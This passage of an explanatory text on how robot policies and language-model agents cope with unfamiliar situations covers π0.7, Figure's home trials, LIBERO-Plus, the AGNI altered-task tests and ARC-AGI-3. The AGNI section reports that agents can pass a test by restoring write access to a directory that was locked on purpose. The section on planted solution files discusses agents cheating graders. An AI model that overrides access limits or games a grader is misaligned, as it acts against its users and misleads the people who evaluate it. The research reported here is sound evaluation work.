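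*π0.7* describes a recent example, the policy π₀.₇, which Ai, Amin and colleagues built at the American company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, most of them in a vision-language model and 860 million in an "action expert", a smaller network that produces the movements. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into a sequence of 50 commands, which covers about one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and then the model predicts a new sequence from newer images.

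Starting from random numbers lets the model produce different good movements in the same situation. Suppose half the people who operated the robot for the recordings reached around a cup on the left and half on the right. The model can go left on some attempts and right on others, whereas a network that learned to output the average would drive the arm into the cup.

Web data could help in a new home because they cover far more things than any robot has handled. But web pages contain no motor commands, so the model still has to connect what it recognises to a movement. π₀.₇ does this partly with a second model, originally an image generator trained on web-scale data. This model takes the current camera images and an instruction such as "open the fridge door", and generates images of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The policy then only has to find commands that lead from the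 current images to the generated ones, which it can learn from recordings of any task.

Recordings from other robots could help because different arms must move differently to get the same result, so the recordings mainly have the task in common. Ai and colleagues collected data from several types of robot setting a table. In one test, π₀.₇ and two earlier models could all set the table with a robot that had not been used to collect data for that task.

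### What imitation leaves out

Training adjusts the policy π to make the recorded commands as probable as possible:

maximise E[log π(a | o, C)]

Here, a is a sequence of commands, o is the recent observations, and C is the prompt, which includes the instruction. The formula has no reward, so most vision-language-action models learn by imitation, although some are also trained with reinforcement learning.

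Pre-trained robot policies are still subject to the limits on policies that reinforcement learning produces, because Ye and colleagues' impossibility result concerns what a fixed policy can achieve in an unexplored environment, however it was learned. Memory can help here too, but π₀.₇ receives at most six past images from each camera, taken a second apart. Those images could show that a door didn't move a moment ago, but they don't go back far enough to show that it didn't move yesterday.

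A policy that imitates skilled operators also gets few examples of how to recover from mistakes. Skilled operators seldom drop a plate, so a policy that drops one may be in a situation its training data doesn't cover. Ai and colleagues therefore included in their training data failed attempts, episodes that earlier models had produced on their own, and recordings in which a person took over from the robot partway through. Some of the episodes came from specialist versions of an earlier model, π₀.₆, that had been trained with reinforcement learning to improve at single tasks such as making espresso.

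In training, the prompt usually includes the speed and quality of the episode and whether the robot was making a mistake, so that π₀.₇ doesn't learn to copy the poor attempts. In use, the prompt always requests the highest quality and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding experiment, Ai and colleagues trained models with and without these labels on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them. The models with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while those without labels could get worse.

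Training on the robots' own episodes also helped. π₀.₇ matched the specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and a version trained without those episodes did worse at all three. But these tasks were in the training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether a robot that has learned to recover from mistakes at one table can do so in an unfamiliar home.

### Chores in unfamiliar homes

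Physical Intelligence designed its 2025 model, π₀.₅, to work in new places rather than to learn new skills or be especially dexterous. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes, and data from fixed robots, laboratories and the web. It could do jobs such as cleaning up a kitchen or a bedroom in homes outside that data, though not always on the first try.

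Ai and colleagues tested π₀.₇ on 14 scenarios in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms. Each scenario was a sequence of three to six instructions to tidy things, use the furniture or clean up a spill. The model followed far more of the instructions than π₀.₅ or π₀.₆. The score counts instructions followed, so a robot that follows five out of six gets most of the credit even if the kitchen is not yet clean.

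Figure, another American company, ran a stricter test of Helix 2.5, its policy for humanoid robots. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced in September that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robot was working in them without new training. The robot had to pick up toys, fold towels and make beds.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes how Figure tested its robot in 30 homes. Figure had trained the robot to do the same three chores, but with data from other places. It set aside the toys, towels and bedding for the test, and an AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores. For each chore, the robot used the same weights in every home.

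A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore:

- The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each.
- It had to fold each towel within three minutes so that the four corners lay within an inch of each other.
- On the bed, the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet had to reach the top third, with the duvet smooth. The limit was a minute per pillow and per side of the duvet.

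If a person stepped in for safety, the trial was a failure.

The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), and at least once in every home, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A policy with the same architecture and data for the three chores, but no pre-training, succeeded in 9% of trials. Since nothing else differed and the scoring was blind, pre-training must account for nearly all of the gap.

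The pre-training data came from Index, a collection of human behaviour that Figure gathers through a phone app. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that the company first tried to buy such data, but that no vendor could supply enough of it with the necessary variety and quality. Helix 2.5 started from random weights, not from a vision-language model like the models described above, and learned from Index alone before it trained on the chores. Its success suggests that data on human behaviour can partly replace the web images and text used to pre-train other robots' models.

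The chores were familiar, however. No single chore made up more than 1.9% of the pre-training data, so towels did not dominate it. But people had uploaded over 16 million videos to Index by its public launch in August 2026, and if Figure trained on all of them, 1.9% would be about 300,000 videos of one chore. The experiment is good evidence of transfer to new homes and new objects, but it did not test transfer to a new chore.

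More data may raise the success rate. Figure trained four models on different amounts of Index data, the largest amount eight times the smallest, and measured how well each model predicted movements it had not seen. The error fell so regularly that the company could forecast the largest run's result from the smaller ones. But lower prediction error doesn't translate directly into finished chores, so the forecast doesn't show how much data a robot would need to succeed 90% of the time.

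According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved. Rented homes also lack some of the mess of lived-in ones, such as the Lego bricks on the carpet and charging cables between the sofa cushions that 凤凰网 mentions.

### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

Ai and colleagues also tested whether a skill could move from one robot to another. They had recorded laundry folding mostly on a small robot with two light arms, and never on their pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, heavier and harder to control precisely. π₀.₇ folded shirts with the industrial arms in 80% of attempts.

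For comparison, ten people tried the same task by remote control. They had an average of 375 hours of experience with the company's robots, but none had folded a shirt with these arms. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. Their lead over the policy was slightly larger on a measure that gives credit for partly folded shirts, where they scored 90.9% and the policy scored 85.6%.

The model adapted its grip to the new arms instead of replaying the recordings. On the small robot, operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the industrial arms, π₀.₇ gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the way they are mounted. The generated pictures of the next stage improved its results, probably because they show how the cloth should look without specifying the movements, so the model can produce ones that work for these arms.

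The human operators were also new to the task on these arms, which makes the test fair to the model but makes their score a lenient standard for correctness. Someone who had practised the task would presumably do better. π₀.₇ was already familiar with the skill and had trained on other tasks with these arms, so only the combination was new.

### Was the air fryer new?

Using an air fryer was further from the robot's training. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a post about the same model, reports that when researchers simply told the robot to load a sweet potato into one, it made a few false starts and did part of the job but never finished.

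The robot did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". After several such sessions, the researchers trained a second policy to give these instructions instead. The robot could then do the job by itself about as well as with a human coach, and nobody had to record new arm movements. This is adaptation rather than zero-shot transfer, but it is an easy kind, because a person who can't operate a robot can still explain how to use an appliance.

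Ai and colleagues had not collected any recordings of the task, though they knew that similar appliances appeared in some of the outside data. Physical Intelligence later did a long search of the training set to find where the model had learned about air fryers. It found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some relevant recordings in DROID, an open-source dataset made with a different type of arm. The company thinks some of the knowledge also came from the web.

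Ai and colleagues admit that they can't determine which tasks are really unseen because the dataset is so large and varied. The model may mostly be "remixing" behaviour from other situations. They argue that such remixing is what it means to generalise by combining skills, and that the user benefits whether or not a task is really unseen, because nobody has to collect data for each new job.

One experiment supports the idea that the model combines skills. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, performance on short new tasks fell substantially. Removing a random 20% did much less harm. If the model had relied on a few training examples that closely matched each new task, the variety of the other data should have mattered less.

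Remixing training data is acceptable under the definition of completeness used so far, since two episodes of closing an air fryer are relevant to opening one. But those episodes make the test less informative about an open world, because it shows what the robot can do when its training data contain scattered parts of the solution. Even then, the robot needed coaching to finish.

The delivery robot's badge reader may be a similar case. If a receptionist said "hold the card against the black box", the robot might open the door, provided it could already pick up a card and hold it against something. The air fryer example suggests that without coaching, the robot would make a reasonable start and then get stuck.

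Ai and colleagues report that success rates across all the experiments often exceeded 90% on tasks in the training data. The rates were between 60% and 80% on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had not done them before.

### Small changes to a familiar scene

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Many models succeed on over 90% of them, but they usually train on the same scenes that researchers test them in. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models after changing one aspect of the scenes at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks that six of the models completed.

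| Model | No change | Camera position | Arm's starting pose | Wording of instruction | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π₀-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
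| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

π₀, a predecessor of π₀.₅, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. These changes don't alter the task at all. A person watching through the new camera would still know what to do.

RIPT-VLA, the model in the table that used reinforcement learning, scores within three points of OpenVLA-OFT in every column, so learning from reward gave no visible protection here. This would be expected if RIPT-VLA practiced in the original scenes, where a policy can earn every reward without learning to cope with a moved camera. But this is only one comparison, and practice in varied scenes might give a different result.

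A camera on the robot's wrist helped more. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of tasks with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. The wrist camera also explains much of the models' tolerance of new lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks using the wrist camera alone. When both cameras were blacked out, performance fell to almost zero.

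The results for object layout combine two changes. Adding extra objects barely affected several of the models, but moving the target object reduced their scores much more, which suggests that they had memorised where it usually was. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π₀.₅ similarly reached for an object's old position.

### Ignoring the instruction

Rewording the instructions had less effect than most of the other changes, but that doesn't necessarily mean the policies understand language well. To check, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. Its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and dropped a lot only on the group with the longest tasks.

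They then asked for a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success rates fell almost to zero, and in the recordings the robots still reached for the original object. The models had seemed robust to rewording because they made little use of the instructions.

The training objective explains how this can happen. Suppose a scene contains soup and sauce, and in every recording of it the robot is told to pick up the soup and does so. The image alone is then enough to predict the movement, so a policy that ignores the instruction fits the recordings as well as one that uses it. A rule that gets the right answer in training from the image alone is called a visual shortcut.

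Now suppose a share s of the recordings ask for the sauce and show the robot picking it up. If we treat the movement as a choice between two objects, the best policy that ignores the instruction picks the sauce with probability s, and its average prediction loss is

−(1 − s)·log(1 − s) − s·log s.

A policy that reads the instruction can reduce this loss to 0. Ignoring the instruction adds nothing to the loss when s = 0, 0.06 when s = 0.01 (using natural logarithms), 0.33 when s = 0.1, and 0.69 when s = 0.5. Training therefore favors reading the instruction only if the same scene occurs with different instructions, and favors it only weakly if that is rare.

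The same reasoning applies to shortcuts within the image. If the soup is always on the left, "reach left" predicts the movement as well as "reach for the soup". If the camera never moves, a fixed link between places in the image and positions of the arm is enough to predict the movement. The recordings don't separate these shortcuts from the intended rules, just as the CoinRun agents' reward didn't separate going right from going to the coin.

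When the training recordings fit two different rules, more varied recordings can settle which one is right, but more cameras or a larger network can't. Ai and colleagues tested π₀.₇ for this weakness by asking it to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, the reverse of what its training data showed. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when it had only been trained to do the opposite. Earlier models struggled with both tasks and tended to repeat the behaviour in their training data. π₀.₇ did much better, though it needed the generated pictures for the second task. A picture of food in the fridge probably helped because it conflicts with the trained behaviour more clearly than a sentence does.

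Scores on LIBERO-Plus have also risen. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) reports a model that completed 77.3% of the 10,030 changed tasks, although it had trained only on the original scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.6% and the original OpenVLA 15.6%. The new model stores some of its internal calculations from successful episodes and reuses pieces of them in similar situations.

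The new model still fails at almost a quarter of the changed tasks. MergeVLA, another 2026 model, averaged 72.0%, but only 59.0% on the longest tasks. Memory is another weakness, and a robot that forgets which cupboard it has already searched will struggle to recover from a wrong first guess. On RoboMME, a set of tasks that require the robot to remember what it has seen or done, Shi and colleagues' model succeeded 48.0% of the time, and only 29.0% on the tasks that test spatial memory. π₀.₅, without any added memory, succeeded 17.9% of the time.

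### Shoes in the fridge

Longer chores give a policy more chances to go wrong. A 2025 competition used 50 of the roughly 1,000 household activities in the BEHAVIOR-1K simulation. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the winning policy, which builds on π₀.₅. Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of it, ten for each activity, with the robot and objects starting in different positions each time.

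The experts sorted the errors they saw into ten kinds. Failure to grasp an object affected the most activities. Often the object lay flat, like a book on a table, and the robot needed to slide it to the edge first. The policy also misjudged how far away things were. Collisions were common too, usually with furniture or other objects the robot was not handling, even though the rooms were not especially cluttered.

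Other errors involved the plan rather than the movement. The robot would pick up an object in each hand, leaving no hand free to open the cabinet. Sometimes it mixed up two activities and put a chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge. These look like actions that would have been right in another recording, though the experts' classification can't confirm this. A policy that chooses movements by how familiar the view is would make this kind of mistake.

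The policy was also inconsistent. For about half of the activities, its scores were skewed towards complete success or complete failure. When Rasouli and colleagues reran the published policy with the official settings, the scores on three activities differed from the published ones by more than 27%. They suspect that the simulator draws lighting and shadows slightly differently each time, and that this was enough to change what the robot did.

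### Why the results differ

The same family of models has cleaned up kitchens in strangers' homes and put a shoe in a fridge. Some of the difference comes from the breadth of training. Helix 2.5 differed from its much weaker comparison policy only in that respect. The LIBERO models finished their training on a few scenes where shortcuts worked.

But broad early training isn't enough if the final stage is narrow. Fei and colleagues attribute the greater robustness of π₀ and π₀-fast to their varied training data. The table supports this for lighting and image noise, but π₀ had one of the worst results when the arm started in a new pose. It had probably learned to handle many starting poses in its earlier training, then came to rely on the single one used in LIBERO. If so, adapting a general robot policy to one office could make it worse everywhere else, and also in that office after someone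 moves the furniture.

The type of change also matters. When a robot enters a new home, the rooms, furniture and objects are new, but its cameras stay in the same positions on its body. In LIBERO-Plus, changes to the camera position and the arm's starting pose hurt performance most, and a manufacturer can keep both the same in every home. Changing the background, which is closer to what a new home changes, hurt the better models far less. The policy would be more likely to fail if the manufacturer redesigned the robot's head or moved a camera by a few centimetres.

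Testers also choose the changes for different reasons. Fei and colleagues were looking for weaknesses in models that other people had trained. Figure and Physical Intelligence chose tasks for their own robots and knew roughly what the robots could do. Neither approach estimates how often a robot would fail in an ordinary week, because nobody has drawn the changes at random from real homes.

Finally, Figure's percentages are not comparable with those from π₀.₇'s kitchens because the tests define success differently. Figure counts a tidy-up as a success only if the whole task is completed, while the π₀.₇ figures count single instructions. Suppose Helix 2.5 tidied the living room at its overall success rate of 56%, with 14 toys to collect. If it handled each toy independently, its success rate per toy would be about 96%, because 0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56. The same robot would therefore score about 96% on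 a test that counted each toy separately.

BEHAVIOR-1K gives partial credit in a way that can also hide damage. Its score is the share of goals that are met at the end, however the robot got there. Suppose the robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. If it puts all three inside but leaves the door open, it scores 3/4, even if it dropped one on the way. Rasouli and colleagues propose a score that multiplies each goal by two further numbers:

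sQ = (g₁p₁h₁ + … + g_N·p_N·h_N)/N

Here g is 1 if the robot met the goal, p is 1 if the object ended up the right way round, and h is 1 if the robot handled it safely. Each is 0 otherwise. The dropped appliance now gets no credit, and the score falls to 2/4. A further version adds goals for things the robot uses but isn't asked to move, so the robot also loses credit for knocking a chopping board to the floor. Figure's rule that a safety intervention counts as a failure also penalizes some unsafe behavior, but only when a person sees the danger in time and steps in.

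## Do language-model agents cope when an assumption behind their plan fails?

In tests from 2026, language-model agents often recovered when an assumption behind their plan failed. In many other runs, they saw evidence of the change but carried on with a plan that no longer worked. Agents should have a better chance of recovering than robots do, because they can get more informative feedback. A robot that pushes a rehung door finds out only that the door did not move, whereas an agent that tries to save a file in a locked directory gets an error message in English, and its training data contained many discussions of such messages.

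### What the agent assumes

A language-model agent for computer work is a large language model connected to a program that runs its commands. The model reads an instruction, writes a command, reads the output, and writes the next command. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the text it reads is the observation, and each command is an action. The growing transcript serves as the agent's memory.

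Developers first train the model to predict text, then often train it further with reinforcement learning on computer tasks, where it receives a reward if an automatic test accepts the result. Both stages add policy knowledge, such as which command sorts a file and where programs are usually installed. The model also learns to act as if its working directory were writable, because in training it nearly always was. An agent that checks this first receives no more reward than one that doesn't, so training doesn't reinforce checking.

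Assumptions like this are hard to list because they depend on the plan as well as the task. If the instruction doesn't name a tool for processing a file, one agent might use a Python library and another a standard shell command, and only the first would depend on the library's version.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh and colleagues therefore look for assumptions in successful runs. Their pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), starts with a task that has three parts: an instruction, a software environment and a grader, which is a script that checks the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 plays every role in the pipeline, which works as follows:

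1. A solver attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. An analyser reads the attempts and lists what they relied on that the instruction doesn't guarantee.
3. A generator proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions. A change can affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do, or how the environment responds.
4. An implementer alters the environment and writes a new solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the new solution passes the grader and the original one fails.
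5. The solver attempts the altered task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, and every successful attempt must have adapted to the change. AGNI rejects the task if the solver cheats the grader.

For example, an agent may have succeeded by writing its output to the directory /workspace. AGNI then makes that directory read-only without changing the instruction or the grader. The old commands fail, but an agent can still finish the task by restoring write access.

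The grader accepts any method of recovery, so an agent can pass by unlocking a read-only directory. Outside a test, an administrator may have locked that directory for a good reason, and the agent would be doing something its user didn't want. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by violating operational constraints, and suggest building environments that test whether agents respect access limits.

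They measure adaptation with three success rates. P_base is the rate on original tasks, P_novel is the rate on altered tasks, and P_disc is the rate on altered tasks when the instruction states exactly what has changed, without advice on how to respond. From these they calculate:

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

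Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of original tasks, 60% of altered tasks, and 81% of altered tasks when the change is disclosed. Its adaptation gap is 30 points (90 − 60), its disclosure gain is 21 points (81 − 60), and its recovery fraction is 0.7 (21/30). Like the generalisation gap, the adaptation gap has to be read alongside the success rates.

### How much success the agents lost

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of paired tasks, with five attempts per task. The largest set, ET-eval, has 140 pairs:

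| Model | Original tasks (%) | Altered tasks (%) | Gap (points) | Share of success lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 34 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 63 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 51 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 63 |
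| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 30.7 | 37 |

On the other two sets, average success fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%.

Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored more than 12 points below both on the altered ones. The ranking of GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reversed. A company that chose an agent by its score on the original tasks could end up with one that performs poorly when the company's software changes.

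AGNI derived the changes from GPT-5.5's plans, but other models rarely avoided them by working differently. Across the three sets, between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs interacted with the changed component, and at most 2.7% succeeded by going around it.

These figures don't measure how often an ordinary software update would make an agent fail, because AGNI searches for changes that break a plan. It also discards any change that GPT-5.5 never overcame in eight attempts, so the hardest changes are missing.

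More reasoning between commands usually helped. When GPT-5.4-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its success on altered tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9% and its gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. For GPT-OSS-120B, success rose from 22.2% to 35.3%, but the gap shrank by only about 4 points. Kimi-2.6 did best on altered tasks at medium effort, succeeding on 74.7%, but its success fell to 70.8% at high effort.

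### Noticing a change without diagnosing it

Telling agents what had changed recovered an average of 71.7% of the adaptation gap, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. Most of the drop in success therefore came from agents not knowing what had changed, and the rest came from tasks that remained harder even with that information.

The transcripts suggest that the agents usually noticed the change. A judge based on GPT-5.5 marked how far each run got in handling it. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 diagnosed the cause in only 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%.

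This fits the large effect of disclosure, since a sentence such as "/workspace is read-only" gives the agent a diagnosis as well as a warning. A failed write command could also come from a typing error, a full disk or a bug in the agent's own script. The models that adapted poorly more often retried an approach that had already failed. On average, they also took less than one extra turn on altered tasks, while GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took between 1.4 and 2.2. SAIL-ON's testers had found a similar gap between detecting a novelty and reacting well to it.

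### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to see whether it could learn to adapt. Most runs used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, and one used a newer method called ECHO. Each training set contained 8,000 tasks. In some sets, AGNI had altered half of the tasks. None of the test tasks appeared in training.

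| Further training | Original tasks (%) | Altered tasks (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 |
| GRPO, half the tasks altered | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 |
| GRPO, every task in both forms | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| The same, with labelled actions | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 |

Ordinary GRPO training raised success rates on both the original and altered tasks but widened the gap between them from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Relative to the original tasks, success on altered tasks was about 80% lower both before and after training, so the model got better at the tasks but no better at coping with a change. When half the training tasks were altered, the gap fell to 28.6 points and the relative loss to about 51%, while success on the original tasks stayed almost as high as with ordinary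 training.

In the last row, the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this requirement to the prompt of an already trained model raised success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training with the requirement from the start raised success to 37.9%. Extra rewards for useful sequences of these labels added at most one percentage point. One such reward, meant to encourage exploration after a diagnosis, cut success to 25.1%.

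AGNI produced the altered tasks for both training and testing, so the test resembles one on new CoinRun levels from the same generator. On altered tasks from a different source, success rose only from 2.7% to 5.0% at best. Training can therefore teach a model to adapt to the kinds of changes AGNI produces, but the evidence for other kinds is much weaker.

Singh and colleagues say their tests cover recovery from a single selected change in a terminal task. The results don't show how agents would handle several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use. Using language models to build and judge the tests may also have introduced biases, and the high cost of training limited how many models the team could train.

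The percentages in the first table may not reflect current failure rates, because stronger models have appeared since. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra, which is also newer than GPT-5.5, by 5.2 points on a test of professional work.

### Ignoring a useful discovery

A change can also make a task easier, if the agent uses it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions into the environments of three existing benchmarks. In two, they placed a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In the third, AppWorld, which tests everyday digital tasks such as managing email and calendars, they added a command to the help text, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

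| Benchmark | Runs that discovered the solution | Runs that opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

GPT-OSS-120B saw the AppWorld note in 97.54% of runs but called the command in only 0.53%. Its success rate rose only from 40.5% to 43.1%, although following the solution would have guaranteed success.

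An agent might leave such a file alone because its training discouraged cheating, so a low rate of use doesn't necessarily show a failure to understand. However, on SWE-Bench, a set of real programming problems, giving agents a dedicated file editor raised their success but made them less likely to look at a solution they had found. A habit of avoiding cheating can't easily explain this, because it shouldn't depend on having an editor. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with the editor fall back on a familiar way of using it instead of examining their surroundings.

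Narrow training had a similar effect, making a model better at one way of working but less likely to try others. A model trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of them on the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for the same model trained on a broader range of terminal tasks. But it used the planted solution less often (3.7% of runs against 6.3%), and over ten attempts it solved a smaller share of the tasks at least once (65.8% against 69.0%).

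More reasoning helped here too. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used 18% of the solutions it discovered at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. Telling it to investigate every file it found also helped. But even with the best settings, agents ignored most of the solutions they discovered. These models were fairly weak by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-OSS-120B was also among the worst at adapting in Singh's tests.

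*LiveGeo* (November 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents on geographic tasks while the world keeps changing. Agents looked up most of their information at the start and seldom checked again after something relevant had changed. In two versions of the test, only 14.1% and 11.8% of runs observed every change that mattered. About three quarters of those runs reported the changes correctly. Only 43.1% and 39.9% of them reached a correct final decision, so some agents gave an answer that didn't fit the situation they had accurately described.

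### Games with no stated rules

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, the agent starts without a reliable plan. Nobody tells it what the controls do or what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, describes original puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move.

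Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols, such as a key that opens a door, and tried to avoid resembling existing games. They assumed only basic knowledge, for instance that objects persist and can collide. People who had never seen the games could solve all of them.

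The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. According to *VISTA* (2026), a completed level scores 100% if the agent matches the human count, up to 115% if it uses fewer actions, and less than 100% if it uses more. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. Thinking time doesn't affect the score, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes before a move, but trying everything takes extra actions and lowers its score.

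In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The latest scores depend heavily on the agent's memory. In the standard test, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", it keeps its earlier reasoning between moves and summarises older material when the conversation gets long. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

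| Model | Standard test (%) | With provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The two columns show results for the same model weights with different memory. The difference was even larger at low reasoning effort, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard test and 98.0% with the adapter. OpenAI had already shown the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this model solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model had got past the first level in the official test. An agent that is able to solve a game can therefore score poorly, mainly because it has to work out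 the rules again after every move.

Whether the adapter makes the test too easy depends partly on what one wants to measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer but rejects software built with knowledge of the games. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

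The scoring has also become more lenient since launch. The human standard was originally the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck. The standard now reflects typical play. Scores from March and December are therefore hard to compare exactly, but the change can't account for most of the improvement, because an agent that doesn't finish a level scores zero on it under either rule. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

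### Where general reasoning replaced task knowledge

The foundation argued in an April 2026 paper that AI models can reason well only in domains that their training covered thoroughly and where they could get exact feedback on their answers. GPT-5.5's results fit this. It solved about three quarters of the altered tasks in ET-eval, where it could draw on extensive knowledge of how computers work, but almost none of the ARC-AGI-3 games. The two scores measure different things, since AGNI does not penalize extra commands, but the contrast is large.

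Other evidence from the same generation of models suggests a narrower problem. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five new games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level without being told the rules, so it could evidently work out unfamiliar rules when it didn't also have to interpret a picture. However, the imitations were only approximate, and the model didn't have to use as few actions as a person would.

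GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of reasoning making up for missing task knowledge. It recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it still had to make, in a compact notation of its own. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the screen. It acquired all of this knowledge of the maze during the game, using a general method that its policy supplied.

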